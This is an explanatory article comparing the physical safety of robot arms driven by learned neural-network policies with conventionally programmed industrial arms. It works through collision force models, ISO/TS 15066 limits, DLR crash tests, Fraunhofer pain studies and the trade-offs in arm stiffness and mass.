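# The Safety of Robots Run by Neural Networks Compared with Programmed Industrial Arms

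## How programmed arms and learned controllers produce motion

An industrial robot is a motor-driven, reprogrammable arm that moves parts or tools through motions a person has programmed in advance. Factories use these arms to weld, paint, pack and load other machines, and typically keep people out of an arm's reach while it runs. A newer kind of robot uses a neural network to compute motion commands from camera images and joint positions instead of repeating a stored motion. Engineers call such a network a learned policy and often pair it with a lighter, softer arm meant for work near people. The safety of the two kinds of robot therefore depends on different things, but the difference is smaller than it first appears because most learned robots keep much of the older control system beneath the network.

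For example, suppose a worker sits at a bench assembling pumps. An arm picks up a half-kilogram metal housing from a tray at the left end of the bench, carries it about 60 centimetres and holds it out until the worker takes it. The arm may be programmed by a technician or run by a learned policy. In either case, it can knock the worker's hand and leave it free to move away, which safety engineers call transient contact, or trap the hand against the bench top, which they call clamping. These two types of contact have different injury limits.

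### The programmed arm

The first step is teaching, which OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, defines in its Technical Manual as generating and storing a series of positions by moving the arm through its intended path. At the bench, the technician uses a teach pendant, a portable control box, to drive the arm to a point above the tray at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The technician stores that point, lowers the gripper to the housing, stores that position too, and goes on to the handover position. OSHA (1987) called this method teach-and-repeat and reported that most robots were programmed that way. The current manual still describes the pendant as the usual tool.

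The resulting program is short. FZI's *Cartesian trajectories for ABB robots (IRC5 controllers)*, documentation from a German research institute, lists the move instructions for ABB arms: a straight line to a target, a circular arc through an intermediate point, and a joint move, in which all the joints finish moving at the same time. An instruction can also set a speed. For a joint move, the technician has taught only the end points, and the tool travels along a curve between them. The arm may therefore swing through a part of the bench that the technician did not intend, and the technician discovers this only by running the program.

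An interpolator fills the gaps. From the stored points it computes a position and a speed for each instant and passes them to a set of nested feedback loops, which *Performance-Driven Cascade Controller Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes for a single machine axis. The outer loop compares commanded with measured position and outputs a speed. The next loop inward compares speeds and outputs a current, and the innermost one drives the motor until the measured current matches. Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, a textbook from MIT, writes the control of a joint as one law:

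torque = k_p × (position error) + k_d × (speed error) + k_i × (accumulated position error)

The k_p term acts like a spring and the k_d term like a damper, while the k_i term removes small errors that would otherwise persist. If a hand blocks the arm, the error persists and the k_i term makes the arm push harder until the motor reaches its limit or a fault check activates.

Users of industrial arms can rarely access these loops. Chen and Wen (2019), in *Industrial Robot Trajectory Tracking Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, worked with ABB's IRB 6640, an arm that lifts 180 kilograms and reaches 2.55 metres. Through an optional interface, it accepts a new set of joint angles every 4 milliseconds, but users cannot access the servo loop that follows them. Yaskawa, Stäubli and KUKA sell similar interfaces, with intervals between 2 and 12 milliseconds. When Chen and Wen commanded sudden steps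 of 2 and 4 degrees, the joints responded late and overshot. The arm does not follow its commands exactly, but its errors are consistent. It returns to a given point within 0.07 millimetres and repeats a path within about 1 millimetre.

A gearbox connects the motor to the joint. Electric motors work best at high speed and arms move slowly, so the reduction is often around 100 to 1, as Tedrake explains. That ratio multiplies the motor's torque by 100 and its inertia, as felt from the arm's side, by 100 squared, or 10,000. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² therefore counts as 1 kg·m² behind the gearbox, and a person pushing half a metre from the joint would feel it as 4 kilograms, not counting the arm's own mass. The total mass a person would feel at the point of contact is the arm's effective mass, which changes with the arm's pose and the direction of motion.

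Stiffness is the force needed to push an arm a given distance off its commanded position, and compliance is the inverse. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre resists a push of 2 centimetres with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2-kilogram object. An arm a hundred times stiffer would resist with 2,000 newtons if its motors could supply that much force. Industrial arms are built stiff for accuracy, which makes them heavy. *The DLR Lightweight Robot*, by Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues, gives their typical ratio of load to own weight as 1:10 or lower. The arm described in the paper, from the German Aerospace Center, weighs 14 kilograms and can handle 15 kilograms at low speed. It has torque sensors in its joints, and software sets its stiffness by impedance control, which makes the arm respond to a push like a chosen combination of mass, spring and damper.

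The control system of a basic programmed arm does not represent the worker at any stage between the taught point and the gripper. If a hand blocks the arm, the control loops detect only a position error and increase the torque to correct it.

### The learned policy

*Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) describes the two main ways to train a learned policy, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning fits a network to demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output whatever the expert did in each recorded situation. For the bench job, a person might steer the arm by remote control through several hundred handovers while cameras and joint sensors record. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, adjusting the network's settings to increase a numerical reward, such as a point for each housing that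 reaches the worker's hand. Developers tend to prefer imitation where a reward is hard to define or trial and error would be dangerous.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pass the next housing", and outputs robot actions. In the models that *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) examines, one stage encodes the image, and a language model then processes the result together with the instruction. Another network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a short sequence of future commands, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk before the next decision.

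The number of commands a robot executes from each chunk before replanning is a safety setting, whether or not anyone treats it as one. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) calls this number the execution horizon and distinguishes it from the prediction horizon, the number of commands the policy generates from one observation. Suppose the bench policy generates 50 commands that cover one second, and the robot executes 25 of them before replanning. At half a metre per second, the gripper travels 25 centimetres based on a single image. The image also ages while the policy computes, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) warns that the physical state may have changed by the time the robot executes the commands. A shorter execution horizon helps, but it requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks. A chunk that arrives late can make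 the motion jump at the join. If the queue of commands runs empty, the controller in *Scaling VLA Serving* pauses the robot until a usable chunk arrives.

The worker's hand is at least in the image that the learned controller uses. Whether it changes the motion depends on the training, and behaviour cloning is unreliable in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

By convention, according to *SPACE* (2026), a policy's action is the command sent to the robot's underlying controller. It specifies joint angles or a gripper pose, either as an absolute target or as a displacement. The network therefore usually supplies a target position, the same sort of quantity that the interpolator computes in a programmed arm, and conventional control software then moves the arm toward it. In *FUNCTO* (2025), a system that learns tool use from a single demonstration, commands arrive 10 times a second.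 Software interpolates between them for a controller that runs at 200 cycles a second and applies a threshold to the position error for safety. The reinforcement-learned policy in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also issues gripper poses 10 times a second. Its controller sends torques to the joints 500 times a second, clips the position error to cap the force at the gripper, and also enforces torque limits. The developers left torque clipping out of the simulated training because it had disturbed learning, so the policy first operates under those limits on the real arm.

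### What changes between the two, and what stays

The low-level controller is the fast loop that turns commanded positions or forces into motor torque. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) calls position controllers the dominant interface for learned manipulation policies, and its control law is nearly the same as Tedrake's, with a spring term, a damper term and a correction for gravity. In the usual learned robot, a neural network therefore replaces the taught points and the program, but the robot keeps the low-level controller, motor and gearbox. A motion planner, which searches an explicit model of the robot and its surroundings for a collision-free path, can also supply targets to this controller. Comparing a programmed arm with a learned one therefore means comparing two sources of targets, and often two different mechanical designs as well. Using a neural network to supply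 the targets does not change an arm's mass or make a heavy, stiff arm gentle.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) finds that current VLAs help choose a sensible plan, while the compliant controller or protective software downstream still enforces the physical limits on force, speed and contact. This layering lets an engineer cap the arm's force without understanding the network.

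The layers are not wholly independent. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy to hold a pose against random pushes through a deliberately soft low-level controller, and the arm behaved stiffly. A policy trained with a different reward yielded smoothly even though its controller was stiff. This is possible because the policy receives the displaced position as an input and can move the target either back against the push or along with it. An engineer can more or less read a programmed arm's stiffness off its controller's settings, but in a learned arm those settings only partly determine the stiffness, mostly in the first instant of contact. A policy that issues 50 commands a second may not move its target for up to 20 milliseconds, and one that is halfway through a chunk may take far longer.

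The humanoid robot described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* is an important exception to the classical bottom layer. One of its networks reasons slowly about the task, another turns sensor readings into joint targets 200 times a second, and a third turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the third network in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Motor drives must still convert its commands into current, but the layer that keeps the robot balanced and governs its contacts is learned, so an engineer cannot assess it by inspecting a few spring and damper settings.

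### Safety functions and the computer that runs them

Both kinds of control work alongside equipment dedicated to safety functions. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a protective stop when someone opens a gate, or a monitor that halts the arm above a set speed. OSHA notes that the parts that carry out these functions must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest of the control system. Engineers often run these functions on a safety controller, a simple, separate, safety-rated computer that can stop or limit the robot regardless of what the main software commands.

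The rating is a performance level, or PL, on a scale from a to e defined in the standard ISO 13849-1. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, publishes a guide to the standard with worked examples, and the sensor maker Keyence reproduces the failure rates in *PL (Performance Level)*. PL d allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. To find the level a function needs, an assessor weighs how severe the injury could be, how often people face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. In the bench job, exposure is high because the worker's hands are near the arm all shift.

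A performance level measures how reliably a protective function works when triggered, but it does not measure the safety of the motion that triggered it. If the learned arm swings toward the worker's face while every component works as designed, the standard does not count this as a failure. Some developers add a safety filter, which is software that changes a policy's command as little as possible to keep the robot within a defined set of safe states. This software does not count as a safety function unless developers build it to a rated reliability, even if it performs well in trials.

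### Four meanings of "predictable"

The usual argument for programmed arms is that they are predictable. In safety, "predictable" can mean at least four things: the arm repeats the same motion every cycle, it stays within a known region, someone can check its behaviour in advance, or a bystander can anticipate what it will do. An arm can have one of these properties without the others.

Programmed arms are good at repeating a motion, to within the fraction of a millimetre that Chen and Wen cite. According to OSHA, their pattern of movement is predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. A learned arm does not repeat its motions by default. It receives a slightly different image in each cycle, and a policy that starts from random numbers can produce different paths even from the same image. An engineer could use the same random numbers every time, but the lighting, the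 arrangement of objects in the tray and the position of the worker's sleeve would still vary.

OSHA uses three terms for the space a robot arm moves in. The maximum space is everything the robot's parts can reach by design, including the tool and the workpiece. The operating space is the portion that the programmed motions actually use, and the technician can map it by running the program. A learned policy comes with no such map, so without further measures the technician has to assume the maximum space. The restricted space is the portion that limiting devices confine the robot to. By OSHA's definition these devices work independently of the control program, so they can be used whether that program is a list of points or a neural network. Of the four kinds of predictability, knowing where the arm can go is probably the easiest to restore in a learned robot. Limiting devices solve only part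 of the problem at the bench, because the handover has to take place inside the restricted space.

The programmed arm is also easier to check in advance, with some qualifications. A technician can run every stored move at full speed and watch, which OSHA's manual calls attended program verification when the technician is within the robot's reach. Programs can be complex, some moves occur rarely, and one program may call another that runs at a different speed, but a diligent technician can still work through the branches. The learned arm has no list of branches, and the range of images it may receive is practically unlimited, so tests can only sample that range. However, an engineer can check the layer beneath the policy beforehand, including its force caps and safety functions.

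Whether a bystander can anticipate the arm depends on the person as well as the machine. Zhang and colleagues class this kind of predictability under perceived safety, with comfort and trust, and separate it from limits on force and speed. A newcomer will not know the rhythm that a worker has learned from watching the programmed arm for a week, and even experience can mislead. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the arm followed that path correctly but struck the worker, who had no idea it was about to move.

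Workers cannot, by default, anticipate the learned arm's motion either. Training on human demonstrations may make the motion look familiar, and Xie and Correll describe the control policies from one such method as smooth and human-like. That familiarity can also mislead workers. When the arm halts above the bench with a housing in its gripper, the worker cannot tell whether it has reached the handover point or is waiting for its next chunk of actions.

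## Working out what a collision would do to a person

Someone assessing the bench job has to estimate the force of a possible contact and compare it with what the body part can tolerate. The usual calculation of force uses the arm's speed and effective mass, and the mass and softness of the body part it hits. The calculation is the same whether the technician's program or the learned policy produces the motion.

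### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as happening along a single line. It represents the arm as a mass, m_robot, equal to the arm's effective mass at the point of contact, the struck body part as a second mass, m_human, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed from these quantities. The arm's speed relative to the person on contact is v, which equals the arm's own speed if the person is standing still.

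As the flesh compresses, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move at the same speed. The compression peaks at that instant, and so does the force. Momentum is conserved, which fixes the common speed:

v_common = v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human)

The arm began with a kinetic energy of ½ × m_robot × v². The two masses moving together have less, ½ × (m_robot + m_human) × v_common², and the compressed flesh holds the difference:

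stored energy = ½ × m_reduced × v², where 1/m_reduced = 1/m_robot + 1/m_human

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Equating the two energies gives a peak force of v × √(k × m_reduced). Putting in the highest force the body part tolerates, F_max, gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m_reduced)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. When a heavy arm hits a light body part, the reduced mass is close to the body part's mass, so making the arm even heavier has little effect on the result.

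The formula matches the one in ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which none of the lost energy returns as rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the load on the flesh peaks before any rebound begins. The model leaves out the force that the motors add during contact. This omission matters most when the body part cannot move away.

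### Where the limits come from

ISO calls clamping "quasi-static contact". A table gives the limits for clamping and for transient contact. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reproduces this table with notes on its origin.

The table gives a pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body and a force limit for each of 12 larger regions. An arm has to meet both. The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults until each felt pressure turn into pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. Three out of four thresholds were therefore at or below the limit, so meeting it is a poor guarantee that a worker will feel no pain.

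DGUV's research institute drew the force limits from 180 literature sources, aiming to prevent even minor injuries, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The limit for a clamped chest is 140 newtons. According to two older papers, the body tolerates a brief load at least twice as high as a sustained one, so the chest limit doubles to 280 newtons for transient contact. The limits for the skull, forehead and face do not double.

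According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the method and the limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for building robots into workplaces. The revision also now uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, not robots, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife.

### Speed limits for the bench job

Suppose the worker leans forward and the arm hits the chest. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the reduced mass is 3.64 kilograms and the speed limit is 280 / √(25,000 × 3.64), or 0.93 metres per second. For an arm with an effective mass of 67 kilograms, the reduced mass is 25 kilograms and the limit falls to 0.35 metres per second. Even an infinitely heavy arm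 could move at 0.28 metres per second, because the chest would be pushed out of its way.

A clamped body part cannot move away from the robot. Zanella and colleagues represent this by letting m_human go to infinity, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot arm's full effective mass. The table applies this to the chest and the hand. The specification gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre.

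| Contact | Force limit | Speed limit, 4 kg arm | Speed limit, 67 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.93 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 0.44 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.42 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.26 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

A free hand is so light that it hardly matters whether a light or heavy arm hits it. When the hand is pinned against the bench top, it can tolerate the heavy arm at only 6 centimetres per second. Using a light arm therefore protects a trapped hand much more than a free one.

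ISO's own method halves the permitted force for a clamped body part but, without this change to the masses, still treats the body part as free to recoil. For the 4-kilogram arm and the trapped hand, that gives a speed limit of 0.71 metres per second instead of 0.26. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, and they find the largest gaps at the neck, arms and hands. The stricter calculation is sensible at the bench, where the worker's hands are near a hard surface all shift.

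### The DLR crash tests

The formula predicts force, and a pain limit gives little indication of the injury an arm could cause by exceeding it. To study injury directly, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove the third version of its 14-kilogram lightweight arm into a standard car-crash dummy at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre. The tests, reported in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), covered speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. In the chosen pose, the arm had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms.

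The dummy's sensors measured head acceleration, neck forces and chest compression. Every injury index fell in the lowest quarter of the range that the European car-safety programme colours green. Much of this result is due to speed, since car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second and the arm could barely exceed 2.

The team then tested a human volunteer. The arm struck the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and the head at up to 1.5, and it was programmed to continue along its path after contact. The volunteer was not injured. The chest impact was almost three times as fast as the pain limit of 0.93 metres per second calculated above, so a pain limit can be far below the speed that causes visible injury. But the test involved only one prepared adult and a blunt impactor, and Haddadin and colleagues go too far in calling it the "ultimate proof" of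 low risk.

To test the effect of mass, the researchers repeated the head impacts with three industrial arms from the manufacturer KUKA, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, and used a simplified dummy head instead of the certified one. The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion, an index that car-safety engineers calculate from the head's acceleration over time. The two heavier arms produced nearly the same values at the same speed, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. The 54-kilogram arm scored lower than the lightweight arm used in the earlier impacts because its tool was mounted on a breakaway flange, so only 1.4 kilograms took part in the impact.

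At its full speed of 3.7 metres per second, the largest arm produced a value of 246, which corresponds to a 3.6 per cent probability of a serious head injury. At 2.9 metres per second, the value was 135 and the probability was 1.2 per cent.

The two-mass model accounts for this levelling-off. At a given speed, the peak force is √(m_robot / (m_robot + m_human)) times the force from an infinitely heavy robot. For a head of about 4 kilograms, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90 per cent of the maximum force. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by a very massive robot to running into a wall at the same speed.

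The force on the head levels off early as the arm's mass increases, because the head is light. Mass still matters a good deal in a collision with the chest. For a 40-kilogram chest, the same expression gives 30 per cent of the maximum force for the 4-kilogram arm and 79 per cent for the 67-kilogram arm.

A collision can also break facial bones even when its Head Injury Criterion is low. The index was designed to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones, and Haddadin and colleagues judge it unsuitable for robots. They measured contact forces in the kilonewton range, enough to break some facial bones. In simulations using the stiffest bone values in the literature, a heavy robot could fracture most bones of the face and skull at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, while the frontal bone of the forehead withstood about 2 metres per second. These simulations err on the safe side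 by up to a factor of two. They predict a forehead fracture at an impact energy of 10 joules, but cadaver heads in drop tests usually did not fracture below 50 joules.

### Clamping the head

Haddadin and colleagues got their clamping results from simulations based on measurements with the real arms, rather than by clamping a person or dummy in front of a 2-tonne robot. In each simulation, the robot hits a trapped head at 2 metres per second and brakes as hard as it can. A force of about 0.66 kilonewtons is enough to break the upper jaw.

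| Arm | Weight | Effective mass | Upper jaw, simulated | Upper jaw, two-mass formula | Forehead, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm | 14 kg | about 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 1.3 kN | 3.5 kN |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 5.2 kN | 16.3 kN |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 27.3 kN | 86.3 kN |

When the head is trapped, every arm breaks the jaw, and all but the lightest break the forehead. The forces do not level off, because the head cannot be pushed along. The simulated jaw forces closely follow the simple formula with m_human set to infinity and a jaw stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. Only the heaviest arm's force differs noticeably from the formula, probably because the impact lasts about a fifth of a second, which gives the brakes time to slow the arm.

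In a simulation, the lightweight arm moving at 1 metre per second pressed on the jaw with 600 newtons, just short of the force needed to fracture it. Haddadin and colleagues therefore consider that speed safe for this arm even with clamping, but they judge safety by whether a bone breaks. ISO/TS 15066 allows only 65 newtons on the face, less than a ninth of the simulated force.

A light arm can also crush someone slowly. When its elbow is almost straight, a small motor torque produces a very large force along the arm, much as a person can push hardest with a nearly locked elbow. In a calculation for the DLR arm, it could press hard enough to break a trapped jaw if contact began within 27 centimetres of full stretch. The gripper moves slowly in this pose, so its speed is no guide to the danger. In the same calculation, the danger zone shrank to about 2 centimetres when the arm detected the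 collision and backed away.

### Softer joints, quick reactions and padding

Haddadin and colleagues simulated a head impact with three joint stiffnesses, starting from that of the DLR arm and going softer. The contact force hardly changed, and the Head Injury Criterion was 28.8 in every case. Engineers had expected springy joints to make impacts gentler by separating the heavy motor from the moving link.

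Timing explains the result. In the measured impact at 2 metres per second, the force on the dummy's head rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the torque in the joint began to rise only after most of that peak had passed. The DLR arm's joints were already flexible enough to keep the motor from adding to the impact, so softening them further would not reduce it. Haddadin and colleagues limit this conclusion to hard contacts and arms of similar design. A very stiff industrial arm behaves differently, and a blow to a soft body part lasts longer, which may give a springy joint time to reduce the force.

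Measurements showed that collision reaction failed for a similar reason. The arm switched out of position control within a millisecond of detecting the contact, but the injury indices matched those from runs with no reaction, because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy quickly enough. The result was the same when the team triggered the reaction from an acceleration sensor in the impactor, which was about as fast as detection could be. Reaction is still useful for clamping, where the dangerous force can build up over a longer time.

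Padding helps because it sits between the arm and the body. Haddadin and colleagues describe a soft covering as an adequate countermeasure but give no figures. Two equal springs in a row are half as stiff as either alone, so under the formula, padding as soft as the flesh it hits would halve k and could raise the permitted speed by about 40 per cent. This holds only until the padding is fully compressed.

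### Effective mass and contact area

The formula's result is only as accurate as the masses and areas used in it. ISO/TS 15066 offers a simple estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the payload plus half the total mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues object that a single number will be too high in some poses and too low in others.

The arms in the DLR tests illustrate both errors. If all 14 kilograms of the lightweight arm count as moving mass, the shortcut gives 7 kilograms, whereas Haddadin and colleagues used about 4. With the half-kilogram pump housing added, an assessor using the shortcut would limit the speed of a chest impact to 0.70 metres per second instead of roughly 0.9. For the KUKA KR500, the shortcut gives at most 1,175 kilograms, compared with 1,870 in the tested pose. Part of the difference presumably comes from the geared-up inertia of the motors, which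 weighing the robot would not measure.

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the shortcut lowers the permitted speed, using a model of the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. They computed its effective mass in 20 directions at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace. For a free chest impact, the shortcut lowered the permitted speed to 57 per cent of the average they obtained from the pose-dependent mass. For the hand, it lowered the speed only to 90 per cent, because the hand's small mass affects the result more than the robot's mass does. If the assessor must also assume that every contact could clamp the worker's face, the limit for the whole job falls to 0.10 metres per second.

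The contact area determines which of the two limits applies. Suppose a corner of the metal housing hits the breastbone over an area of 0.2 square centimetres. The pressure limit for a transient contact there is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so the corner may press with at most 48 newtons, even if the pressure is uniform. That lowers the speed limit for the 4-kilogram arm from 0.93 to 0.16 metres per second. Turning the housing so that a flat face hits first would protect the worker more than any likely reduction in the arm's weight.

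Zanella and colleagues state that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permitted speed, which is true only of the pressure limit. At the breastbone, the force limit is the stricter one once the area exceeds about 1.2 square centimetres, so widening it further does not raise the permitted speed under the current table. The paper treats the tabulated forces as pressures spread over a nominal square centimetre, but according to DGUV's notes, the force limits were derived separately from the injury literature.

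### The Fraunhofer pain studies

The force limits and the doubling rule were based on published literature, and between 2015 and 2019 the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation set out to test them on people. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report about 29,000 individual results from roughly 110 volunteers. For clamping, a hand-cranked rod pressed on the body until the volunteer released it with a switch. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kilograms at gradually increasing speeds until the volunteer felt slight pain and said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones kept the volunteers from tensing before the blow. The two probes were a square aluminium block with rounded edges and a broad piece of foam.

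Behrens and Pliske propose limiting chest impacts to 110 newtons at the breastbone and 120 newtons at the pectoral muscle, compared with 280 in the current standard. The highest pain threshold they recorded at the breastbone was 240 newtons. The true maximum may be higher, because they recorded the last force applied as the threshold for any volunteer who felt no pain at the pendulum's top speed. Even so, the current limit seems high enough that almost anyone would report pain.

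Doubling the clamping limit to get the impact limit allowed too much force at the breastbone, where people tolerated only 1.2 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, and too little at the end joint of the forefinger, where they tolerated 2.8 times as much. The proposed limits for the hand are therefore close to the current ones or higher, at 250 to 320 newtons for an impact on the back of the hand and 360 to 480 on the palm. With the new data, the hand limits for the bench job stay roughly the same and the chest limit falls by more than half.

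Pressure is harder to judge. When a control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz tests, their pressure thresholds were much lower at most points. At the breastbone, for example, the threshold was 70 newtons per square centimetre, against 120 in the Mainz study. Behrens and Pliske recommend replacing the Mainz limits. Eleven people are weak grounds for rejecting results from a hundred, but the forces in the two studies agreed far better than the pressures did, which suggests that the teams measured or analysed pressure differently. A South Korean study from 2019 came closer to the Fraunhofer values.

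Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, used the pendulum data to measure the body's stiffness under impact. They found 25.6 newtons per millimetre at the breastbone, almost exactly the chest value in the current table, but only 9.0 at the pectoral muscle. The forehead's stiffness was 233, well above the table's 150. They warn that combining new limits with the table's stiffnesses would give wrong results and could endanger workers.

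With the new breastbone figures and the same 40-kilogram chest, the 4-kilogram arm may move at up to 0.36 metres per second and the 67-kilogram arm at up to 0.14. Those speeds are about 40 per cent of those calculated from the current standard. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

Haddadin and colleagues at DLR argued in 2009 that the robot standard of the time, which limited speed to 0.25 metres per second, was far too strict. The Fraunhofer data suggest that the standard that replaced it is too lenient. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the DLR team was trying to prevent fractures and the Fraunhofer team was trying to prevent pain. Crash tests can't settle which of these a workplace should prevent, because that is a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

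Zanella and colleagues assume that pain comes before injury, so that a limit on pain also protects against bruises. Slides by Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, cast some doubt on this. In a pilot study, the Fraunhofer team struck volunteers on the arm and hand repeatedly, with more than a week between blows, until a bruise or swelling appeared. They found that injury occurred at lower thresholds than pain, and that magnetic resonance imaging revealed damage that visual examination missed. The largest group had 14 people, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, a worker could be bruised without having felt any pain.

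### What the source of the motion changes

The learned policy affects these calculations only through the speed, pose and tool position it gives the arm at impact. When the 4-kilogram arm hits the chest, the force peaks after about 19 milliseconds, and a policy that issues ten commands a second will usually not have produced its next one by then. The low-level controller can run a few cycles in that time, but the motors can do little in response.

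For the programmed arm, the technician can read all three inputs from the program. The arm passes the worker's chest in a known pose, at a known speed, with a known side of the housing in front. An assessor can calculate a limit for each stretch of the path and slow the arm only where necessary, such as in the last few centimetres above the tray, where it could trap a hand.

Under the learned policy, the arm may reach the same handover point with its elbow bent on one cycle and almost straight on the next, or with a corner of the housing in front. Unless something else restricts the arm, the assessor has to assume a collision that combines the highest effective mass of any reachable pose, the highest speed the safety functions allow, and the sharpest edge the gripper might present.

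At the half metre per second assumed for the bench policy, the 4-kilogram arm would hit the chest of a person who is free to move back with about 150 newtons. That is below the current limit of 280 newtons but above the 110 that Behrens and Pliske propose. At the same speed, the arm would press a hand trapped against the bench top with about 270 newtons, nearly twice the limit for the back of the hand in either table. The policy would therefore have to move the arm at half that speed wherever the bench top is within reach, which in this job is nearly everywhere.

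## Choosing how stiff and how heavy the arm should be

The collision limits favour a light arm, but the usual industrial arm weighs many times what it lifts because it has to be stiff. Its stored program cannot detect that the gripper has missed the housing by a millimetre, and its position sensors usually sit at the motors, where they do not register bending further along the arm. Accuracy at the gripper therefore depends on a mechanism that bends very little and bends the same way every time.

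### What rigidity buys

Manufacturers state an arm's repeatability, which is how closely it returns to a point it has visited before. KUKA's data sheet for the *KR 16 R1610-2*, a mid-sized industrial arm, gives a repeatability of 0.04 millimetres, a weight of 255 kilograms and a rated load of 16 kilograms. The data sheet for the *KR 210 R2700 extra* gives 0.06 millimetres for an arm weighing just over a tonne. KUKA's *LBR iiwa* (2023) describes a light arm with torque sensors in its joints, a commercial descendant of the DLR arm. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (Gealy, McKinley and colleagues, 2019) describes Blue, a low-cost research arm built at Berkeley for work around people, which is at the opposite end of the range from the heavy industrial arms.

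| Arm | Weight | Rated load | Reach | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA KR 210 R2700 extra | 1,068 kg | 210 kg | 2.70 m | 0.06 mm |
| KUKA KR 16 R1610-2 | 255 kg | 16 kg | 1.61 m | 0.04 mm |
| KUKA LBR iiwa 14 | 29.9 kg | 14 kg | 0.82 m | 0.15 mm |
| Blue | 8.7 kg | 2 kg | 0.70 m | 3.7 mm |

The iiwa carries nearly as much as the KR 16 at less than an eighth of the weight, but its repeatability is about four times worse. The iiwa is lighter partly because it has a shorter reach.

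Any arm also sags under load. Uhlmann, Fielers and colleagues (2026), in *Stiffness Enhancement by Means of Situational Coupling of Two Collaborative Robots*, pushed sideways on the gripper end of a UR10e, a 33.5-kilogram arm sold for work near people. They measured a stiffness of 96 newtons per millimetre in one direction and 57 at right angles to it. At the lower stiffness, the half-kilogram pump housing would shift the gripper by less than 0.1 millimetres, and a 5-kilogram casting would shift it by almost 1 millimetre. A technician can cancel a constant sag by teaching the point with the load already in the gripper, but the program cannot correct for sag that varies because the load changes from one cycle to the next.

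Stiffness also affects how long the arm shakes after it stops. An arm vibrates at a frequency proportional to √(stiffness / mass), and Wang, Zhang and Pan, in *Machining with Flexible Manipulators*, put the lowest vibration frequency of a large industrial arm at around 10 cycles a second. If its damping is a tenth of the amount needed to prevent oscillation, a 1-millimetre swing takes about half a second to shrink to 0.05 millimetres. An arm with the same mass and a quarter of the stiffness takes twice as long. A welding line would lose that extra half second at every stop, though a worker waiting for a housing would hardly notice it.

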